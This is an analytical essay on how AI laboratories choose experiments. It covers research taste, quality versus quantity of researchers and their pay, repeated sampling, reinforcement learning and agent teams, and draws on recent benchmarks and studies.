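Suppose the laboratory chooses its 1,000 experiments from 10,000 candidates, and a result is useful if the experiment was truly among the best tenth. The values of ρ in the table are only illustrative.

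| Correlation ρ | Average gain, in standard deviations | Useful results a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | about 220 |
| 0.6 | 1.05 | about 390 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1,000 |

Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the average gain. To get the same gain with a ρ of 0.3, the laboratory would need a selection intensity of 3.5, which means picking about one candidate in 1,700. It would have to judge 1.7 million candidates instead of 10,000.

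This improvement matters more when chips are scarcer. Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 adds nothing if the laboratory can run all of its candidate experiments, 0.24 standard deviations if it can run half of them, 0.53 if it can run a tenth and 0.80 if it can run a hundredth.

The benefit of better judgement is also limited. Perfect judgement would multiply the average gain by 1/ρ, which is 3.3 for a laboratory whose ρ starts at 0.3 and 1.7 for one that starts at 0.6. After that, the laboratory can improve only by finding better or more varied candidates. If all its candidates were one standard deviation better, the experiments it chose would be too, whatever its ρ. More varied candidates would help because the absolute gain is ρ · i multiplied by the standard deviation of their true values.

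Most tests of AI judgement use pairs of ideas, and the model has to pick the better one. For two candidates drawn at random, the chance of picking correctly is:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The chance is 60 percent when ρ is 0.3 and 70 percent when ρ is 0.6, so a difference of ten percentage points on such a test can mean twice the gain from selection. Telling 60 percent from 70 percent reliably takes a few hundred pairs, and many of the tests are smaller than that.

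### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had AI models predict which of two methods had done better on most of the benchmarks in a conference paper that compared them. The methods might be two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, for example. The models read descriptions of both methods but did not see the results.

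Off-the-shelf models, including OpenAI's o3, got only about half the pairs of methods right. An answer counted as wrong if the model changed it when the two methods appeared in the opposite order. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up earlier papers. It got 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs right.

Twenty-five researchers who specialise in language models also judged 45 pairs, as did the trained system. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority was right on 22 pairs, while the system was right on 29. The system's seven-pair lead could partly be luck. The researchers also spent only about nine minutes on each judgement, much less than anyone should spend before committing months of work.

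Published papers leave out most ideas that failed, so they are an unrepresentative sample of research ideas. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, which researchers had implemented for another study. It got 21 right, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is fairly weak evidence that the system can judge new ideas.

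*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training. Cheaper models trained on past results predicted which ideas would win at least as well as the leading general models did. The paper does not show that a laboratory would get better results by choosing its ideas this way.

AI models do much better at predicting citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, one with clearly more citations. Their best trained model picked the more-cited paper 82.7 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 81.6 percent of the time without special training. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, published after the period its training data covered.

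Predicting which paper will be cited more is easier than predicting the result of an experiment, because an abstract usually reports the findings and the topic is a strong clue to citations. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model preferred a paper on a training algorithm to one on generating training data, partly because algorithms stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible reason to expect more citations, but it isn't evidence that the algorithm works.

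In TastyBench, an earlier benchmark also based on citations, models had to rank 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they gained citations. Leading models from late 2025 did poorly. All the papers came from one narrow area and already had at least 20 citations, so their topics were much less useful for predicting the ranking.

Even a perfect predictor of citations could be a bad guide to which experiments to run. Popular topics attract more citations, so a laboratory that chose its experiments by expected citations would tend to work in crowded areas, where a rival would soon have made the same discovery.

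### Agreeing with experienced researchers

Another approach is to compare a model's preferences with those of experienced researchers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

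The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher on 60 percent of the pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77 percent. Most other leading models did about as well as chance. Each model's margin of error is about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 is only narrowly better than chance. Its agreement with the researcher rose with more time to think, from 48 percent at the lowest setting to 60 percent at the highest.

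The estimate for researchers is uncertain too. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people, which adds noise. On the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both, agreement was 83 percent. But these pairs were selected because one proposal seemed clearly better. Before the discussions and this selection, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time.

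Each proposal answered a research question, and some of the models' errors came from giving too much credit for answering the question well, although their instructions warned against this. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60 percent comes from the same setup, it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

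Agreeing with researchers is useful only if the researchers are right. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether experts' judgments were right for ideas about new ways of prompting language models. Experts had scored the ideas, 24 from an AI system and 19 from people, before anyone tried them. Si and his coauthors assigned each idea at random to one of 43 researchers, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

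Before the experiments, reviewers gave the AI system's ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and people's ideas 4.6. Afterward, the averages fell to 3.4 for the AI system's ideas and 4.0 for people's. The final difference between the two groups could be chance, but the larger fall for the AI system's ideas very probably isn't. The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work, and the AI system was good at proposing methods that sounded as if they would. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so current models may do better.

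This experiment also gives a direct estimate of ρ for expert judgement. The correlation between ideas' overall scores before and after the experiments was 0.16 for people's ideas and −0.09 for the AI system's. With so few ideas, either figure could easily be off by 0.4, and noise in the final scores also lowers the correlation. A true ρ of 0.3 is therefore possible, but 0.6 seems unlikely. A model that imitated these reviewers perfectly would have the same ρ as them, however well it scored on a test of agreement with them.

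### Steering a project

Researchers also use taste during a project, when they decide what to do next. Anthropic picked out 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour in sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. It gave various models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It judged the proposal better in 51 percent of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 64 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

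These moments favour the models, because they include only cases where the researcher's choice turned out badly. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and the models' proposals won only about 20 percent of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second, it would match the researchers overall only if they chose badly in about two thirds of their decisions. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, because all the models were tested on the same moments.

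A research project requires a long series of decisions about which experiments to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two papers that were not yet public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and rented chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as if they were conference submissions. One got 2 out of 6 and the other got 1, both clear rejections.

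The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem themselves. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also sensible, and similar to the ones the authors had started with.

The agents were bad at learning from their results. They gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing direction.

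Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a tiny sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the faults they described, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few failed attempts, would count against any paper.

### Why the results disagree

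The formula for pairs makes it possible to express several of these results as a correlation.

| Who judged | Yardstick | Correct | ρ, if the pairs were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues' system, published methods | Benchmark results | 77% | 0.75 |
| The same system, unpublished ideas | Benchmark results | 63.6% | 0.41 |
| Best trained model of Tong and colleagues | Citations | 82.7% | 0.86 |
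| Fable 5, proposals of Baig and colleagues | A researcher's preference | 60% | 0.31 |
| Other researchers, same proposals | A researcher's preference | 77% | 0.75 |

These are correlations with different things, and only the first two rows come close to measuring the ρ that matters to a laboratory. Some are also too high, because Tong and Baig and their colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap between the two items, and such pairs are easier to judge.

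The comparisons with people differ for similar reasons. Experts did no better than chance when predicting the results of experiments in a few minutes, but they agreed with each other on proposals that one of them had already found clearly better or worse. The same model can therefore beat experts on the first test and lose to them on the second.

Training also matters. GPT-4.1 improved from about 52 to 77 percent after training on past experiments. The models that judged safety proposals had no such training, which may partly explain their low scores. Training models to judge proposals would be harder, though, because there are plenty of published benchmark results but few reliable judgements of research proposals.

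Research taste matters less when a project has a clear score and each attempt costs little. Anthropic had a group of agents work on using a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, although their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, so the agents could find out which ideas worked by trying them.

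The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had no such score, so they had to decide what would count as an answer and when to give up on an approach. Choosing a large training run is hard even when the score is clear, because each run takes so many chips that a laboratory can do only a few. The laboratory has to rely on small experiments and on judgement about which results will hold at full scale, and none of these tests measures that judgement.

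## How far apart AI researchers are in quality

AI laboratories pay a few researchers far more than the rest, which suggests that they consider these people much better. In a May 2026 essay, Epoch AI estimates that annual pay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a superstar at a leading laboratory. Superstars earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who make around $1 million a year. These figures are rough, and those for superstars come from news reports.

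Many of those reports concern Meta, which tried to recruit leading researchers from its rivals in 2025. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) describes reported offers of up to $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. The median research scientist at Meta earned about $400,000 a year, so the largest offers were nearly 190 times as high. By comparison, the median chief executive of an S&P company earned $17.1 million in 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

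The exact terms of Meta's offers are uncertain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta's Andrew Bosworth told employees the figure was the total compensation of some new hires, not a signing bonus.

### The superstar effect

A hundredfold gap in pay doesn't require a hundredfold gap in ability. The economist Sherwin Rosen showed how small differences in ability can lead to huge differences in earnings, which he called the superstar effect. The effect arises only when one person's work can reach a huge market and a larger quantity of ordinary work can't easily replace it. An actor's film can reach millions of people at once, while a truck driver can make only one delivery at a time. Epoch AI notes that American actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for actors,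 while truck drivers at the 90th percentile earn 1.4 times the median for truck drivers.

AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT's almost one billion users all rely on the same few models, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them. Because chips are scarce, hiring more people is a poor substitute for choosing experiments better.

In Epoch AI's example of ten large experiments, a superstar learns something from three and a very good researcher from two. Suppose a very good researcher costs $1 million a year, and the third lesson would raise the company's revenue by half a percent. The most the company would pay the superstar then depends on its size:

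| Company's annual revenue | Value of the third lesson | Most it would pay the superstar | Ratio to a very good researcher's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0.1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 |
| $2 billion | $10 million | $11 million | 11 |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $101 million | 101 |

The superstar is 50 percent better than a very good researcher in every row, but the largest company would be willing to pay her 101 times as much. She will get close to that only if another company values her as highly.

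The table assumes that all very good researchers learn from the same two experiments. If a second very good researcher would learn from a different experiment, the company could get the third lesson by hiring that researcher for another $1 million. It would then never pay the superstar more than $2 million, however large its revenue.

High pay is therefore better evidence that quantity can't replace quality than that the gap in quality is large. Meta could have hired almost 190 median research scientists for the price of its largest offer. Its managers evidently didn't expect those scientists to achieve as much as the star, but they could have believed this whether the star was 1.5 times or 15 times as good as each of them. Epoch AI points out that if a hundredfold pay gap reflects a hundredfold gap in quality, using AI to simulate a top researcher could speed up progress much more than simulating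 an average one. If the superstar effect causes most of the pay gap, the advantage could be far smaller.

### Secrets, management and racing

Companies also pay for things other than research ability. A researcher who changes employers knows the results of expensive experiments that her new employer hasn't run. In the earlier example of ten approaches where only one works, knowing the right one saves the new employer 4.5 tests on average. If each test costs $10 million, her knowledge is worth $45 million, even if she is no better at research than the company's existing staff. But that knowledge doesn't help with the next problem.

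Nolan (2025), in *Meta's $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*, reports that Google DeepMind prevents some researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months after they leave, while paying their full salaries. It gets no research from them during that time, so it is paying only to keep them and their knowledge away from rivals.

Many star researchers also manage teams. A manager who makes 50 people 5 percent more productive adds as much output as two and a half extra researchers would, regardless of how good her own experiments are.

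Competition between companies raises pay further. Epoch AI suggests that they are competing for a prize that could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the prize is $10 trillion, a 1 in 100,000 increase in the chance of winning it is worth $100 million. Companies might therefore pay a researcher far more than her work is worth to society. They might also overestimate how much quality matters.

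### Estimates from inside the laboratories

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) took a more direct approach in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, asking how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and 3.25 times for research taste alone. If the effects of taste and other skills multiply, the other skills account for a factor of about 1.9.

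Separating taste from other skills may be somewhat artificial. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, doesn't treat taste as a separate skill. Kwa sees the early stages of taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a more detailed forecasting model that Kokotajlo and Lifland later helped build. The model assumes that research taste is lognormally distributed and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. That percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so σ is about 0.42 and each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile is about 3, as it was for Q among physicists.

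These ratios describe how much faster a whole company would advance, so they belong outside the parallelisation exponent λ. To convert them into headcount, one raises them to the power 1/λ. With λ at 0.5, this means squaring them:

| Estimate | Speed of progress, top compared with median | Median researchers needed to replace each top one |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of eight, all skills | 6.25 | 39 |
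| Survey of eight, research taste | 3.25 | 11 |
| AI Futures Model, research taste | 3.7 | 14 |

If λ were 1, the last two columns would be the same. If the extra researchers had to share a fixed number of chips, a company would need even more researchers.

The leading companies hire selectively, so the gap across the whole field is larger than the gap within them. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading company has three to ten times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. If so, the best researcher at such a company has roughly 10 to 30 times the taste of a typical AI researcher.

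### How much to trust the estimates

Eight friends of two forecasters aren't a representative sample, and none of them has seen a company in which everyone is as good as the best researcher. They may also judge which colleagues are best by those colleagues' greatest successes, which depend a lot on luck. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite differences in pay as further evidence of a large gap in ability, but the superstar effect could explain much of those differences.

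The AI Futures Model assumes that taste is lognormal, and its developers also used a survey of 12 people to check this. The answers about median, 90th-percentile and top researchers roughly fitted the assumption. But even if the 12 people had been a random sample, a 95 percent confidence interval for the median answer would stretch from about the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. The developers put little weight on the survey and acknowledge that many of the model's other inputs are intuitive guesses.

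It is also unclear how much a company would gain from copying its best researcher. The AI Futures Model uses the average taste of everyone in the company, which is only about 1.09 times the median if σ is 0.42. Raising everyone to the 99.9th percentile would then make research 3.4 times as fast. But if the best researchers already choose most of the experiments, copying them would add much less, because the company already benefits from their taste. In their earlier forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a value in between, assuming that making everyone as good as the best would speed up a real company by a factor of 2.5, the square root of 6.25.

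Researchers disagree about whether anyone can be much better than average at choosing experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. One argued that many people are already very good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can get. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, in which case finding more of the best ones could matter a great deal.

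The earlier example of choosing 1,000 experiments from 10,000 candidates somewhat supports the more sceptical view. A laboratory with a ρ of 0.3 would need to raise it above 0.9 to get 3.25 times as many useful results from the same candidates, which noise probably makes impossible. A threefold gap in taste is more plausible if the best researchers also think of better experiments and learn more from the results.

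### Measured performance

There is little direct evidence of how much AI researchers differ when they work on the same problem. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR published in 2024, human experts had eight hours for each attempt. About 18 percent of their attempts scored zero, and 24 percent matched or beat a strong reference solution. Most experts made only one attempt, so the scores don't separate ability from luck or from the difficulty of the task. The tasks were also small and self-contained. As Epoch AI notes, real projects can involve millions of lines of code, unclear goals and a lot of coordination.

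The public contest to train GPT-2 as fast as possible shows how unequal individual contributions can be. The Muon optimiser saved as much training time as about 20 successive improvements, each the size of the better of the two AI entries. Keller Jordan, who led the work on Muon, also started the contest and set several of its early records. However, early entrants had more easy improvements to choose from, and the list of records doesn't show how many failed attempts each person made.

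A laboratory could learn more about how much researchers differ in skill by giving several of them the same questions and the same number of chips. But if skill explains 20 percent of the variance in a single project's success, each researcher would need to complete 16 projects before skill explained 80 percent of the variance in their average success.

### Meta's recruits as a test

If the people Meta recruited are much better researchers than its existing staff, its models should improve a lot. But better models could also have other causes. While it was hiring, Meta promised its new laboratory far more compute per researcher than its competitors had, and it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The recruits also brought knowledge of what had worked at other laboratories.

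Meta also began this recruiting drive after developers gave its Llama 4 model a lukewarm reception. If Llama 4 fell short partly because of bad luck, the next model would probably have been better even without new staff.

The people who accepted Meta's offers may not have been the best researchers either. In June 2025, Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) reports that Meta hired four researchers from OpenAI later that month. If Altman was right about who his best people were, even an accurate measurement of what the recruits added would underestimate the value of the best researchers.

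Poor results wouldn't prove that the recruits were ordinary, because people from different companies need time to learn to work together. Jaravel and colleagues found that inventors who lost a regular partner were still producing less eight years later, and a researcher who moves to Meta may leave several such partners behind.

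## Stronger models or more agents for the same compute

Quality and quantity are easy to compare in AI systems, because anyone can run the same model on the same problem hundreds of times and add up the cost. Meta, by contrast, can't find out what 190 median scientists would have achieved in place of one star.

A laboratory with a fixed compute budget for a problem can use it for one long run of a strong model, many separate runs of a weaker one, or a team of agents that divide the work and communicate. Each added agent leaves less compute for the others.

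### The chance of at least one success

If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the k tries are independent, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a weak model solves a problem 2 percent of the time, and a strong model solves it 20 percent of the time but uses ten times as much compute per try. The same compute allows 50 weak tries, with a 64 percent chance of at least one success, or 5 strong ones, with a 67 percent chance. The two options are nearly equal because a strong try has about the same chance of success as 11 weak ones and uses as much compute as ten.

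This assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that the weak model can never solve half of the problems and has a 4 percent chance on each of the others. It still averages 2 percent on a single try, but its chance of solving a problem in 50 tries is now only 44 percent. There will also be problems the strong model can never solve, though probably fewer. The table includes a case where it can never solve a quarter of the problems.

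| Model | 50 weak or 5 strong tries | Ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, 2% on every problem | 64% | almost 100% |
| Weak, 4% on half of the problems | 44% | 50% |
| Strong, 20% on every problem | 67% | almost 100% |
| Strong, 27% on three quarters of the problems | 59% | 75% |

The larger the compute budget, the more the result depends on which problems a model can solve at all, and a model's score on a single try doesn't measure that.

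### Where extra tries stop helping

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on the same problems up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one try solves. On a set of real software issues, the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open model, rose from 15.9 percent with one try to 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one try.

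More attempts could also be better value for money. Five tries by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of the issues for about $11 in total, while one try by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51. But the better choice depended on the task. With the same amount of compute, a small Llama 3 model always had higher coverage on mathematics problems than one almost nine times its size, while the larger model nearly always did better at competitive programming.

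These results also show that the problems varied widely in difficulty. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02 percent of the programming problems with one try and 7.1 percent with 10,000 tries. If its chance of success had been the same on every problem, it would have solved 86 percent with 10,000 tries. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none in 10,000 tries.

Repeated attempts reach a limit with stronger models too. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* analyzed 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It found that another 100 runs would not uncover a large group of additional problems that GPT-5 could solve. Even with runs from many other models included, the share of problems solved at least once would probably level off below 70 percent. That limit applied to models from 2025, and a better model can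 raise it.

### Does training add abilities or reliability?

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This clearly raises p, the chance that a single try succeeds, but researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems that the original model could not solve with any number of tries. If training only raises p from 2 to 20 percent, the original model can match the trained one with 11 times as many tries. If training adds new abilities, more tries will not let the original model solve the problems that require them.

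*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them when both had enough tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a mid-sized original model solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because 24 out of 25 of the hardest problems that one original model solved on an easier benchmark had at least one solution with sound reasoning.

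Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A common training method has the model try each problem several times and reinforces the tries that score above the average for that problem. If every try fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore helps least with the problems the model can't yet solve.

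The proposed remedy is to show the model a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at the edge of the model's ability, then continue with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems the models solved within 256 tries was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models. Ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered that share by half a point. But the method needs a teacher that can produce good solutions, so it is less useful to a laboratory whose best model is the one that is stuck.

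Reinforcement learning may add abilities without a teacher when a model has to use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested a small model on questions that require two searches in sequence, such as the nationality of a film's director. With 64 tries at each of 100 questions, the original model answered 77 correctly at least once, and the trained model answered 81. The trained model answered five questions that the original never did, and missed one that the original had answered.

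A split of five to one could easily be luck, since a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if gains and losses were equally likely. A more convincing comparison is with a second copy, which Zhai and colleagues trained on the same problems by having it imitate expert solutions. The copy trained by reinforcement learning answered nine questions that the imitator never got right, and the imitator answered only one that the reinforcement learning copy never did.

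All these experiments used fairly small models, and training at the largest laboratories may work differently. On this evidence, much of what reinforcement learning adds is reliability. A laboratory could also get that reliability by running the original model more times, if it can tell which attempts succeeded.

### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the tries gives the right answer, but someone still has to pick that answer out to use it. Brown and colleagues tested two common ways of doing this without an answer key: taking the most frequent answer, and having a second model score them all. On a set of mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 tries to 98.4 percent with 10,000, but the share of problems for which these methods picked the right answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent at best. With 10,000 tries, the methods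 missed a right answer that was among the tries for more than half of the problems.

Even a good checker can accept more wrong answers than right ones when right answers are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones, and the laboratory uses the first accepted answer. For every 100 tries, the checker accepts 2 right answers and about 5 wrong ones from the weak model in the first example, and 20 right and 4 wrong from the strong model.

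| | 50 weak tries | 5 strong tries |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a perfect checker | 64% | 67% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 29% | 83% |
| Success with the imperfect checker | 28% | 62% |

More tries can't raise the weak model's success above 29 percent, because they bring in wrong answers as fast as right ones.

In AI research, checking an answer often means running an experiment, which uses scarce chips. Suppose 50 weak tries cost $2 each, 5 strong tries cost $20 each, and testing any answer costs another $20. Each set of tries costs $100 to produce, so the two options look equally good until testing is included, which brings the total to $1,100 for the weak tries and $200 for the strong ones. A laboratory could save money by having an AI model judge the answers first, but most leading models did about as well as chance when Baig and colleagues had them judge research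 proposals.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics avoids much of this difficulty, because software can check a formal proof almost perfectly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a set of 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues such problems, chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. It gets one try at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

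A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

On its own, a score of two against zero would be weak evidence that Astra is better, but Epoch ran Astra on the same problems again, often with a larger budget. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report how often it succeeded:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
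|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra solved problem 74 every time, once for $47, while each of the other models failed with $300. The same money buys about twice as many tokens from GPT-5.6 Sol as from Astra, so this is good evidence that quality matters more than quantity on that problem. However, the other models had only one try each, so we don't know whether Sol would have solved it in ten tries.

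For Astra, most problems were either easy or out of reach. It failed 172 times in a row on the 56 other problems, so its average chance of success on them was probably below 2 percent per attempt. Extra attempts raised the number of solved problems from two to five, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run. The comparison is rough because some of that money went on solving the same problems again and trying different set-ups.

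The $300 limit was also inexact. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered Astra's spending at Sol's prices. Astra's failed attempts in the benchmark run actually cost about $550 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by not counting a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405. They couldn't correct for the effect on Astra's pacing, since its budget display had shown more money left than there was.

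Requiring a formal proof probably lowers the scores. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled another well-known Erdős problem with an 18-page written proof. A later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because nobody had yet formalised a result that the proof relied on. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

People have since solved more of the problems, with and without AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that AI companies' announcements often omit how many attempts failed and what they cost. Without those figures, we can't tell how much of this progress came from a better model and how much from a larger budget.

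### Teams of agents

Agents working as a team can split a problem into parts and check each other's work, which separate runs can't do. But their messages use compute, and each agent sees only some of what the others know.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a Google-led study, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same total number of steps. In the first kind of team, an orchestrator assigned the work and combined the results. In the second, the agents discussed the problem as equals. The third had both an orchestrator and discussion among the agents, and in the fourth, the agents worked independently.

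| Task | Single agent's score | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so in financial analysis the best team scored 63 percent. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3 percent.

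Teams did well when the work split into parts that didn't depend on each other. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news about a merger while another went through company filings. The parts of a Minecraft task, however, had to be done in order. To craft a certain kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the wall. One agent could see both the recipe and the inventory immediately, but the teams assigned them to separate agents and then used up their steps on messages.

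Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to the results from all 260 combinations of model, team and task. More capable models scored significantly higher, while the number of agents had no significant effect of its own. Adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This suggests that teams become less useful as models improve, though the equation predicts only a little over a third of the variation in new cases.

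The study provides little evidence about large groups, because no team had more than four agents. It also provides little evidence about repeated sampling, because the programs that ran the independent teams joined the agents' answers together without a vote or a check. One agent's correct answer could therefore get lost among the others' mistakes. None of the tasks was open-ended research. The closest was fixing software, and each combination was tested on only 20 issues.

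Newer evidence gives no general reason to prefer teams. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a preregistered study, concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who proposes a team for work with users. In mathematics, Adamczewski and Bloom let models delegate work to subagents, although on an earlier benchmark of open conjectures, agents that could do so were no more accurate than a basic agent.

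### Many agents with the same idea

Extra agents also help less when they all produce the same ideas, though copies of one model do vary somewhat. For example, Astra's six solutions to problem 74 seem to contain three distinct arguments.

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, tested how much the variety of an agent's ideas matters on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. Each agent starts with up to five ideas for a solution and then improves them. Across 11,000 runs with six models, agents whose first ideas used more kinds of model architecture won more medals. That could simply be because better models think of more varied ideas.

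In one experiment, some agents were told to come up with similar ideas, to test whether variety itself helps. These agents used at most two kinds of architecture in 70 percent of the competitions, compared with 40 percent for the others. The share of their attempts that won a medal was lower by 6.9 percentage points for one kind of agent and 8.4 for another, with both kinds using the same underlying model.

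Less variety probably explains much of the fall in medals, but simpler ideas may explain some of it. When the researchers removed the mention of diversity from the ordinary agents' instructions, they also removed a request for a simple first idea and more advanced ones later.

Other studies found a weaker link between variety and performance. In *FML-bench* (2025), agents that explored more widely tended to do better when they ran on the same model. When the same agent ran on different models, variety was not decisive, because the models' other abilities also mattered. A later study of the same name, *FML-bench* (2026), compared six research agents on 18 tasks and found no significant link between final performance and either variety or compute used. Broad searches did better when improvements were rare, while agents that kept refining their best solution did better when improvements were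 plentiful. So a laboratory needs variety mainly when good ideas are hard to find.

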